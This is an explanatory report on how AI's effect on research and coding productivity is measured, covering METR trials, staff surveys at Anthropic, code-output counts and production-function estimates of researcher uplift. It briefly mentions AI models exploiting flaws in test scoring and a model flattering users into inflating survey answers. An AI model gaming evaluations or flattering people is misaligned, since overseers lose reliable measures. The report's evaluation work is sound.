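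The other three options do not require anyone to give up AI. Observational data, such as code records and agent transcripts, include the enthusiasts who avoid trials. METR notes that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But that figure does not show what people would have produced without AI, and people use AI mostly where they expect it to work. Researchers can also use questionnaires to ask the same people about the value of their work, but the answers depend on the kind of judgement that was so inaccurate in the first trial.

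METR's remaining option is to keep building evaluations, in which agents do tasks by themselves. These avoid the problems of recruiting people, but a high score may not mean that the work is useful. In informal research listed in its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### METR's work since February 2026

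As of November 2026, neither the *Notes* nor METR's *Updates*, a separate list of announcements, includes a third trial of developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June mentions a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling under studies of automation in AI research and software engineering.

The survey, published in May, is METR's main later study of productivity. METR asked 349 technical workers about their work around March 2026. Their median estimates were that with AI they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question, and worked 3 times as fast. These figures are well above those from the repeat trial, but the survey covered different people and a later period, and METR warns that the answers may be too high.

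The same report suggests a follow-up that could help with the next trial. METR had asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and it suggests asking again with a real chance that they lose access. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and researchers would learn how strongly they object to working without AI. If researchers also chose at random who lost access, they could compare the two groups' work over that month, including the kinds of tasks that developers withheld from the repeat trial.

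## What randomized trials cost and how soon they can warn

METR's first trial had 246 tasks, just enough to distinguish a 19% slowdown from no effect. Tracking how the effect changes takes many more tasks, because researchers have to compare two noisy results. It also takes months, during which developers' tools keep changing.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Two tasks that look alike can take very different amounts of time, even with the same tools. In a small trial, several slow tasks may land in the AI group by chance, making AI look harmful even if it makes no difference. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error in the estimate. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

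Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If AI has no effect, only 5% of trials will produce such a result by chance. If AI's true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of trials will underestimate it and miss the threshold. *Statistical power* is the probability of getting a significant result when the true effect has a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires a true effect of 2.80 standard errors, or 0.84 above the threshold.

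The first trial's confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so tasks took between 1.02 and 1.39 times as long with AI. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is:

(ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.079

Multiplying this by 2.80 gives 0.22, which corresponds to tasks taking about 25% longer, so a trial of this size has 80% power only for slowdowns at least that large. If the true slowdown was 19%, METR had about a 60% chance of a significant result.

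Now suppose METR runs the trial twice and wants to know whether AI's effect on working time has changed by 10%, a factor of 1.1. Both estimates contain chance errors, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of one wave. Each wave therefore needs a standard error of:

ln 1.1 / (2.80 × √2) ≈ 0.0241

This is less than a third of the original 0.079, so each wave needs nearly eleven times as many tasks:

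246 × (0.079 / 0.0241)² ≈ 2,650

Tasks in the first trial took two hours on average, and METR paid $150 an hour. The table gives the pay for trials of different sizes. Calculated the same way, the pay for the first trial was about $74,000.

| Change between waves | Tasks in each wave | Pay for each wave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,650 | $795,000 |
| 25% | 485 | $145,000 |
| 50% | 145 | $44,000 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 50 | $15,000 |

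The calculation treats every task as independent, but tasks by the same developer have much in common, so a fifteenth task from one person adds less information than a first task from someone new. METR's repeat trial had more than 800 tasks, but its confidence intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 455 tasks like those in the first trial, which suggests that this or some other source of noise matters. With that much noise, detecting a 10% change would take around 4,700 tasks in each wave.

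Adding tasks to a trial reduces only chance error. If developers refuse to work without AI, a larger trial will give a more precise estimate with the same bias.

The bottom rows of the table matter most for a warning signal, because an outsider who fears a sharp acceleration doesn't need to detect a change as small as 10%. A doubling would probably show up in a trial of about fifty tasks, although with so few tasks the result would depend heavily on who took part.

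### Staff and preparation

The cost of a trial includes paying participants, recruiting and training them, checking that they follow the rules and analysing the data. If each developer completed about 15 tasks, a trial with 2,650 tasks would need more than 170 developers, three times as many as in the repeat trial.

One biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) describes the trial, in which the research organization Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. According to the post, whose writer helped run the trial, skilled organizers are scarcer than money. Building a benchmark can cost as much as a trial. The post estimates that one well-known biology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every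 new model, but this is less useful if the benchmark becomes too easy within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

### Other trials of AI coding tools

Most other trials of coding tools have reported gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes the two best-known, both of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes a trial at Google. The "Dear Diary" trial, at another company, found no significant effect on output over three weeks, according to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, an online summary of such studies.

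| Trial | Participants | What researchers counted | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2023 | Developers writing a simple web server | Time for one set task | 56% faster |
| Google, 2024 | Nearly 100 of its engineers | Time for one set task | 21% faster |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company | 4,867 developers | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| "Dear Diary", 2024 | Staff of one company | Code changes, pull requests and development time | No significant difference |
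| METR, 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Time per task on their own projects | 19% more time |
| METR, 2025–26 | 57 open-source developers | Time per task on their own projects | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new); neither significant |

These results disagree less than they seem to, because the trials used different measures. At Microsoft, developers with Copilot submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, and at Accenture 7.5% to 8.7% more. But the number of pull requests also rises when developers split the same work into more of them. Measures also vary across the wider research on coding assistants, where Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes. A single study typically used five.

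The participants also differed. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gains in the three-company trial came mainly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code showed little or no measurable speedup. The senior developers' result is much closer to METR's first result than the trial's 26% average is. Google's estimate of a 21% speedup is also less certain than it looks. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of whether AI assistance makes code harder to maintain, notes that the speedup was not significant after controlling for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

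All the trials of 2023 and 2024 are too old to show what AI does for developers now. They tested assistants that mostly completed code, before agents could take over whole tasks. METR's first trial, which used tools from early 2025, is also out of date. Of the trials in the table, only METR's second took place after developers had widely adopted agents, and METR considers its data unreliable. The older trials still help researchers design new ones, for instance by showing how much the result depends on experience and on what researchers count.

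### How old a result is when it appears

METR collected the data for its first trial between February and June 2025 and published the result in July. Becker and colleagues note that developers did most of the tasks in February and March, so a typical observation was about four months old at publication. The repeat trial began in August 2025, and METR reported on it about six months later, on 24 February 2026.

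METR's time horizons give some idea of how much AI models can improve in six months. When the repeat trial began in August 2025, METR had just estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of these estimates, added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, according to its update log. That was four days before METR reported on the trial. METR first estimated that model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, more than six times its estimate for GPT-5.

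Part of the increase came from changes in METR's method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours and 34 minutes. In March, METR removed a statistical penalty that had made its fitted curves too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, and gives a new figure of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If the correction lowered GPT-5's value by 0 to 20%, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4.2 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 when both are measured the same way.

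The tools changed greatly during the trial, though a longer horizon need not shorten developers' work in proportion. Between August and February, METR's log also gained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and several other models. Developers who kept up with new releases were using different tools at the end than at the start, so the trial's result is an average over several generations of tools.

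Measuring a time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR. The test runs should take about a day, but researchers also have to set up the model, restart failed runs and check whether the model exploited flaws in the scoring. METR doesn't cover every release, and in May 2026 it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The faster measure is also imprecise. METR says the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the set. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap reflects the small number of tasks. The task lengths are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or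 more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

### Trials inside AI companies

Open-source developers are a substitute for researchers at AI companies, whose work matters most here. Chan and colleagues include a trial of AI research tasks among their fourteen metrics. It would give matching tasks to people working without AI, to AI systems working alone, and to mixed teams. The rules for the mixed teams, such as whether people may redirect the AI or take over part of its work, would be fixed in advance.

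The gap between mixed teams and people without AI approximates researcher uplift. The gap between mixed teams and AI alone shows how much people still contribute. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, a company could automate such tasks with little loss.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such a trial as moderate. Skilled machine-learning researchers are expensive to recruit, and someone has to design the rules and the matching sets of tasks. But where results for human experts already exist, having AI systems do the same tasks costs little.

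Comparing results over time is harder. A company can rerun an old model under nearly the same conditions, but it can't do that with last year's participants, who have since gained experience. If the next group is more skilled, AI may seem to help less even though it has improved. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such trials. The solutions it describes include standard task libraries and testing infrastructure with numbered versions, so that researchers know exactly what changed between trials. But reused tasks can leak into training data.

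No leading AI company is known to have published a randomized trial of AI tools on its own AI researchers. Anthropic has published a survey, not a trial, of 132 of its engineers and researchers. The closest example is the Google trial, whose participants were full-time engineers working in the company's own development environment. It shows that an AI company can run a trial on its staff, but it tested only one set engineering task, which is a small part of AI research.

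The entry for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* in a public registry of experiments describes a longer trial at an unnamed technology company. The company gave AI tools to a randomly chosen group of sales and support staff, ran the experiment over several quarters in 2024 and 2025, and then rolled the tools out to the whole firm. Stanford researchers analysed the results but saw only aggregate figures from the company's own team. An AI company could offer outsiders a similar arrangement, but the outsiders would still have to trust the company's handling of the data.

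Lost work is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a company's tasks take two hours with AI and four without it. In a trial of 2,650 tasks, half of them without AI, the company would lose about 2,650 hours, or 66 working weeks for one person. A firm with hundreds of engineers could absorb that, and a trial of fifty tasks would lose about 50 hours. Staff might still resist, and the company might not want to publish the result. Chan and colleagues point out that good results from mixed teams could undermine a company's marketing of autonomous agents, while good results from AI alone could alarm the public.

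A company could avoid taking AI away from anyone by giving a new internal model to half its researchers a few weeks before the rest. This would measure how much the new model adds to the previous one, but not the total effect of AI. If each model adds only about 10%, the trial would have to be large. Researchers would also have to use only the tools assigned to their group, which is difficult among colleagues. In the "Dear Diary" trial, only 75% of participants did so. If a quarter of each group used the other group's tools, the measured effect would be half the true one, and the trial would need four times as many tasks.

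### Too slow to warn, or needed for calibration?

AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR's post on the biology trial. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running. Anyone who relied on trials alone would learn about an acceleration months after it began. Forecasting from the last result is a poor way to get an earlier warning. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR staff member, reports that software engineering predictions made in mid-January for the whole year already seemed much too conservative a month later.

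Yet METR's post argues for more trials, perhaps one every six months, to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in the biology trial, access to AI did not significantly improve novices' chances of completing the three core laboratory tasks. The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk. It was useful even though the models were no longer the newest, because it showed that a high benchmark score implied less practical help than people had assumed.

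Trials could serve the same purpose for measures of AI research. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 agent sessions would have taken without AI. For seven members of METR's staff, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. METR regards these as rough upper limits on the true uplift and suggests checking the method against a randomized trial. If the transcripts gave a factor of 4 for a group of developers and a trial of the same people gave 1.5, researchers would know how much to discount estimates from the cheaper transcript method.

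Such a check could be small. If the results were as noisy as in METR's first trial, about fifty tasks would be enough to distinguish an uplift of 1.2 from one of 2. A larger difficulty is that the discount may change. Developers may start giving agents more low-value work, or a company may encourage habits that look good in the transcripts. In either case the estimate would rise faster than real uplift, and only another trial would reveal the gap. This is a good reason to repeat small trials regularly instead of waiting to run one large enough to detect a 10% change.

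A trial can also underestimate uplift, which is the more dangerous error. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although this might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. People who take months to learn a tool will show less uplift in a short trial than they eventually get from it. If researchers then used the trial to lower the estimate from a faster measure, they could dismiss a real acceleration. The post therefore recommends half-yearly trials only where companies can tolerate the risk between trials and reverse a decision afterwards. A company that restricts a model after a late warning can't undo the research the model has already helped to complete.

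## Surveys of research staff

Asking researchers how much AI helps them costs far less than running a trial, and a company can do it while a model is still in internal testing. Outsiders usually can't study the model at that stage, so staff opinion may be the best early evidence about it. Anthropic has used surveys to estimate researcher uplift and to help decide whether a model was capable enough to require stricter safeguards.

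### What the questions ask

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking staff what percentage speed-up they get from AI on each type of task, how many hours a week it saves them, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The speed-up question is about how much AI helps researchers, while the replacement question is about how much of the work a company could automate.

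To answer the speed-up question, people have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. They would have chosen other tasks, asked colleagues for help or left some things undone. In a footnote to its survey, METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a small website with AI. The website would have taken 30 times as long without AI, so the week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. The academic could truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9, but without AI they would not have built the website, and their research would hardly have suffered.

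People can also understand "uplift" in several ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes between having every employee work four times faster, having four times as many employees, and doing last week's tasks in a quarter of the time. If a survey doesn't specify which meaning to use, respondents may answer different questions.

Survey answers also change as staff get used to AI tools. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a tool because it is new, then underrate it once they expect more from it. They may also stop thinking of a fully automated task as part of their job, and so leave the largest time savings out of their answers.

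### Anthropic's poll of 130 researchers

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without any AI model. The comparison covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the academic's website. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower". It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR had found developers overestimating their gains. It still considers large gains plausible.

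In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic argues that this uplift would not double the pace of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic uses a doubling, or two years of progress in one, as a threshold for dangerous acceleration. It estimates that reaching this threshold through researcher productivity alone would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what was observed.

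Redwood Research disagrees with both figures. Its post guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was as useful as having everyone at Anthropic work about 1.55 times faster. But if the uplift really were 4, the post argues, progress would already be close to double speed. It uses this rough formula, where U is researcher uplift:

overall research speedup = ⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓

The post attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because algorithm research also depends on computing power. The post considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference:

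| Researcher uplift | Speedup, exponent 0.3 | Speedup, exponent 0.55 | Speedup, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

An uplift of 40 would produce only a doubling if the exponent were about 0.25, slightly below this range. So even a perfectly accurate poll could not show whether Anthropic was near its threshold, because that also requires knowing how much research depends on computing power.

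Redwood Research also complained that Anthropic had not published the question or said how long people spent on it. Anthropic later described the method in the system card for another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had been more open about its earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers. It published the questions and said it recruited people through internal channels and direct outreach.

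### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to measure the value of people's work as well as their speed. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

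METR expected the median for speed (3) to be higher than the medians for value (1.4 to 2), but it did not expect answers to the value questions to differ from one another. It had worded two questions to match, so that someone who would have needed two months for last month's work should also say that they would have produced half its value in one month. People's answers to the two still differed noticeably.

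The highest of the three medians was about 1.4 times the lowest. When METR asked about March 2025 and March 2026 in the same words, people reported uplifts of 1.3 and 2, a ratio only slightly larger. A company that changed its wording between surveys could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for an acceleration.

METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views on AI or used it in unusual ways. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. It removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they had too many problems, such as contradictory answers about whether AI raised or lowered productivity.

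People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thinks, with low confidence, that its employees gave more accurate estimates because they knew about its 2025 trial. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work.

METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. In another case, AI agents seemed to be producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the quantity of work had grown more than its value.

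### Do the estimates match measured effects?

METR knows of only one study that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure, its own 2025 trial. Developers in that trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their median answer of 4 would correspond to a true uplift of about 2.7.

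That figure is close to the 2.8 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code output, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The developers in the trial used much weaker tools, and there is no particular reason to expect people's error to stay at 1.5 as the tools improve.

Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments have. METR cautions that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Better tools could explain part of the difference.

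METR's survey respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3 for how much AI helped in March 2025. The developers in the 2025 trial gave a similar estimate at the time, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey respondents worked on different projects, so they were not necessarily wrong. Still, the two groups could agree because they share the same mistaken impression.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview also suggests that first impressions can be too favourable. In the early weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only claims in the model's favour.

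### The survey of 16 staff on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to help decide which safeguards its safety policy requires. Its survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was meant to help determine whether the model required AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), one of the policy's levels of safeguards. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomous work.

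The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The same employees estimated their productivity gain at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

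METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, found the survey inadequate for this purpose. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw a 1% chance, although only the first group's view should worry the company. METR called this a significant problem. It also doubted that employees could judge how much more someone might get from a model they had barely used.

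One of the five respondents never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR still thought it inaccurate to say that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR rated several other problems as minor. Anthropic mentioned ASL-4 in the survey's title and told staff in the opening that their answers would be a main input to the decision. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

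The small sample was another minor problem. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 staff at random, five of them initially giving such answers would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff doing so.

METR also objected to the conclusion Anthropic drew from the survey. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, staff could correctly say that the model had not fully automated research. Progress might still be much faster in that case.

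METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A survey would be most valuable as a warning when a company uses a model only internally, and in that case there is no evidence from public use.

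Anthropic then surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time Anthropic did not follow up, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold and considered the survey consistent with this, but based the judgement mainly on its experience of using the model, as assessed by the officer responsible for its safety policy.

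The two surveys initially had nearly the same share of worrying answers, 5 of 16 and 5 of 18. Anthropic talked to the five respondents who gave them in the first survey, but discounted the answers in the second without talking to the people who gave them. It may have been right both times, but a survey gives little warning if the company expects to explain such answers away.

### Hard to train for, easy to influence

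A developer would find it very hard to train a model to do well on a staff survey, for much the same reasons as with a trial, but a model that flatters its users might raise their estimates of the speedup.

It is easier to influence the people involved. If a survey can trigger burdensome safeguards or delay a release, staff know which answer will cause trouble for their colleagues. Those running the survey also decide whom to ask, how to define an entry-level researcher, which answers to challenge and how to summarize the results. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the result can be too reassuring.

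In a comment quoted by thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas said it is hard for outsiders to trust a company's judgement of a messy question "whose answer you have pressures to think should resolve in your favor". He suggested that an AI model whose character is well understood could judge such questions from confidential material. Another commenter asked whether the model's verdict would change if someone gave it an unreasonable summary to assess.

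A company may want a high uplift figure to attract customers and recruits, but a low estimate of the model's ability to replace staff so that stricter rules don't apply. If a safety rule were based on the uplift figure, the company would also have a reason to want that figure to be low.

Anthropic could have avoided some of this by following up with a few of the eleven people who chose the lowest option, since they might have misunderstood the threshold too. It could also have decided before the survey which answers it would follow up on, and published the original answers beside the revised ones.

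### How to improve the surveys

METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people give any percentage. Percentages also make it possible to check people's judgement over time. If someone gives a 10% chance to many different developments, about one in ten should happen. This check works only for questions with a clear outcome, and people may never agree on whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

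More specific questions would make surveys more useful. Anthropic later published a longer survey on Mythos Preview, which thezvi summarizes. Most respondents did not expect the model to become a full replacement within three months, but they gave it nearly even odds of managing week-long ambiguous tasks. A company could check the forecasts by giving the model some tasks of that length.

METR and Redwood Research recommend surveying different people. METR recommends larger samples and suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work with less bias. Redwood Research prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not typical. It would also prefer that an outside organization run the same survey at every company. A few well-informed people may well give better estimates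 than a large poll, but a company could choose people who share its view.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would make changes in reported uplift easier to interpret. Suppose everyone always overstates uplift by a factor of 1.5. If true uplift rises from 2 to 3, they will report 3 and then 4.5, so the survey will correctly show a 50% increase. The method fails if people's errors change as they get used to the tools. METR hopes to survey its respondents again, which would also show whether their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 matches what they report then.

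As another check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary, but METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and much of the benefit of AI at work goes to the employer.

Researchers could also ask participants in a randomized trial the survey questions and compare their answers with the measured effect. But METR found in its repeat trial that the developers with the highest expectations of AI tended not to take part, so a correction based on such a trial might not apply to them. Agent transcripts offer a rougher check. METR treats its transcript estimates as upper limits, so a survey answer above the estimate from the same person's transcripts is probably too high.

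Questions about how people spend their time avoid the imagined comparison. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, giving instructions to an AI or checking its output. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff might object to the monitoring. But even a rough record can expose implausible claims. For example, to produce four times as much of the same kind of work, someone would have to cut the time all of that work takes by three-quarters, including meetings and reading. METR already has answers about working time and AI use from its 349 respondents, and suggests using them to estimate a plausible range of uplift.

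## Code output and what it says about research output

Companies can also measure how much code their staff produce. These counts are easy to collect, up to date, and cover everyone who writes code. They also don't require staff to imagine how they would have worked without AI. But an increase in code shows an increase in research output only if the extra code contributes to research.

### The share of code that AI writes

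Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and that human developers review the code.

Anthropic attributes over 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to its model Claude. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of such code, so the lower figure may describe Anthropic's products better than its research. The lower figure is probably also an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code, and ordinary software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

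Outsiders can count only the AI code that carries a visible trace. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of commits in public GitHub repositories by early 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI in 17% of pull requests across the AI projects of 224 organizations. Both figures are probably too low, since developers often submit AI code under their own names.

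These shares measure how much of the coding is automated. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and has AI add 300 lines that nobody needs, AI writes 75% of the code but the work is no faster. The share also can't exceed 100%, so at a company already at 80% it has little room to rise, however much the tools improve.

Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai himself called Google's percentage "meaningless" in October 2026, because AI now influences all the code the company touches. He instead cited counts from the four weeks after Google launched its model Gemini 4 Argon, when engineers submitted 30% more code changes and the number of changes they had to reverse fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* cautions that these figures do not establish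 how much of the improvement came from AI. Four weeks is also a short time for faults to appear.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise

Output per person can keep rising after AI writes nearly all the code. At Anthropic, merged code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but the company gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in the introduction to its page and as 2024 in the main text. According to the main text, output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

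If output was constant from 2021 to 2024, the baseline is the same whether it covers 2024 alone or all four years. Including 2025 raises it. Kwa puts output in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the old level. If output averaged 1.75 times that level over the year, and each year counts equally, the average for 2021–2025 is 1.15 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average would be 9.2 times the 2024 level.

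Anthropic also describes the rise as applying to "the typical engineer" in one place and to engineers "on average" in another. Kwa treats the figure as total code divided by the number of contributors. That average may not match the median contributor's output, because a few people running many agents could account for much of the increase.

With an eightfold rise in output per engineer, the 20% of code that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output before AI. Engineers are unlikely to write more code by hand now than they did then, so much of the unattributed code is probably Claude's or automatically generated.

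Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity but not quality. Anthropic also says it does not reward people for the number of lines of code they write.

### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa derived his estimate of researcher uplift, about 2.8, from the eightfold rise. He used a *production function*, an equation economists use to relate what goes into a process to what comes out. The simplest version, named Cobb-Douglas after its inventors, is:

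Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of researchers' other work, such as thinking, reading and writing. β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

Assume that AI helps only with coding. In this model, researchers do best to keep dividing their time as before, so N does not change. If C grows by a factor M, the uplift U is:

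U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Each doubling of code multiplies research output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

The Cobb-Douglas equation makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Cobb-Douglas sets σ at 1, but nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa also used a more general equation in which σ can vary:

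Y = [β·C^ρ + (1−β)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Let g be the factor by which AI raises the code a researcher produces per hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, both before and after AI, then:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For each value of σ, one can find the g that produces an eightfold rise in code and calculate the uplift from it.

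| Elasticity σ | Code per hour of coding (g) | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so total code can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. That speed frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed produces the same eightfold rise.

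How completely the effects cancel depends on M. For values of σ near 1, Kwa finds that changing σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by about:

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The middle term is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code output rose twentyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 for σ = 0.5 and 6.0 for σ = 2. A higher count therefore leaves the uplift more uncertain, even if every line remains as valuable as before.

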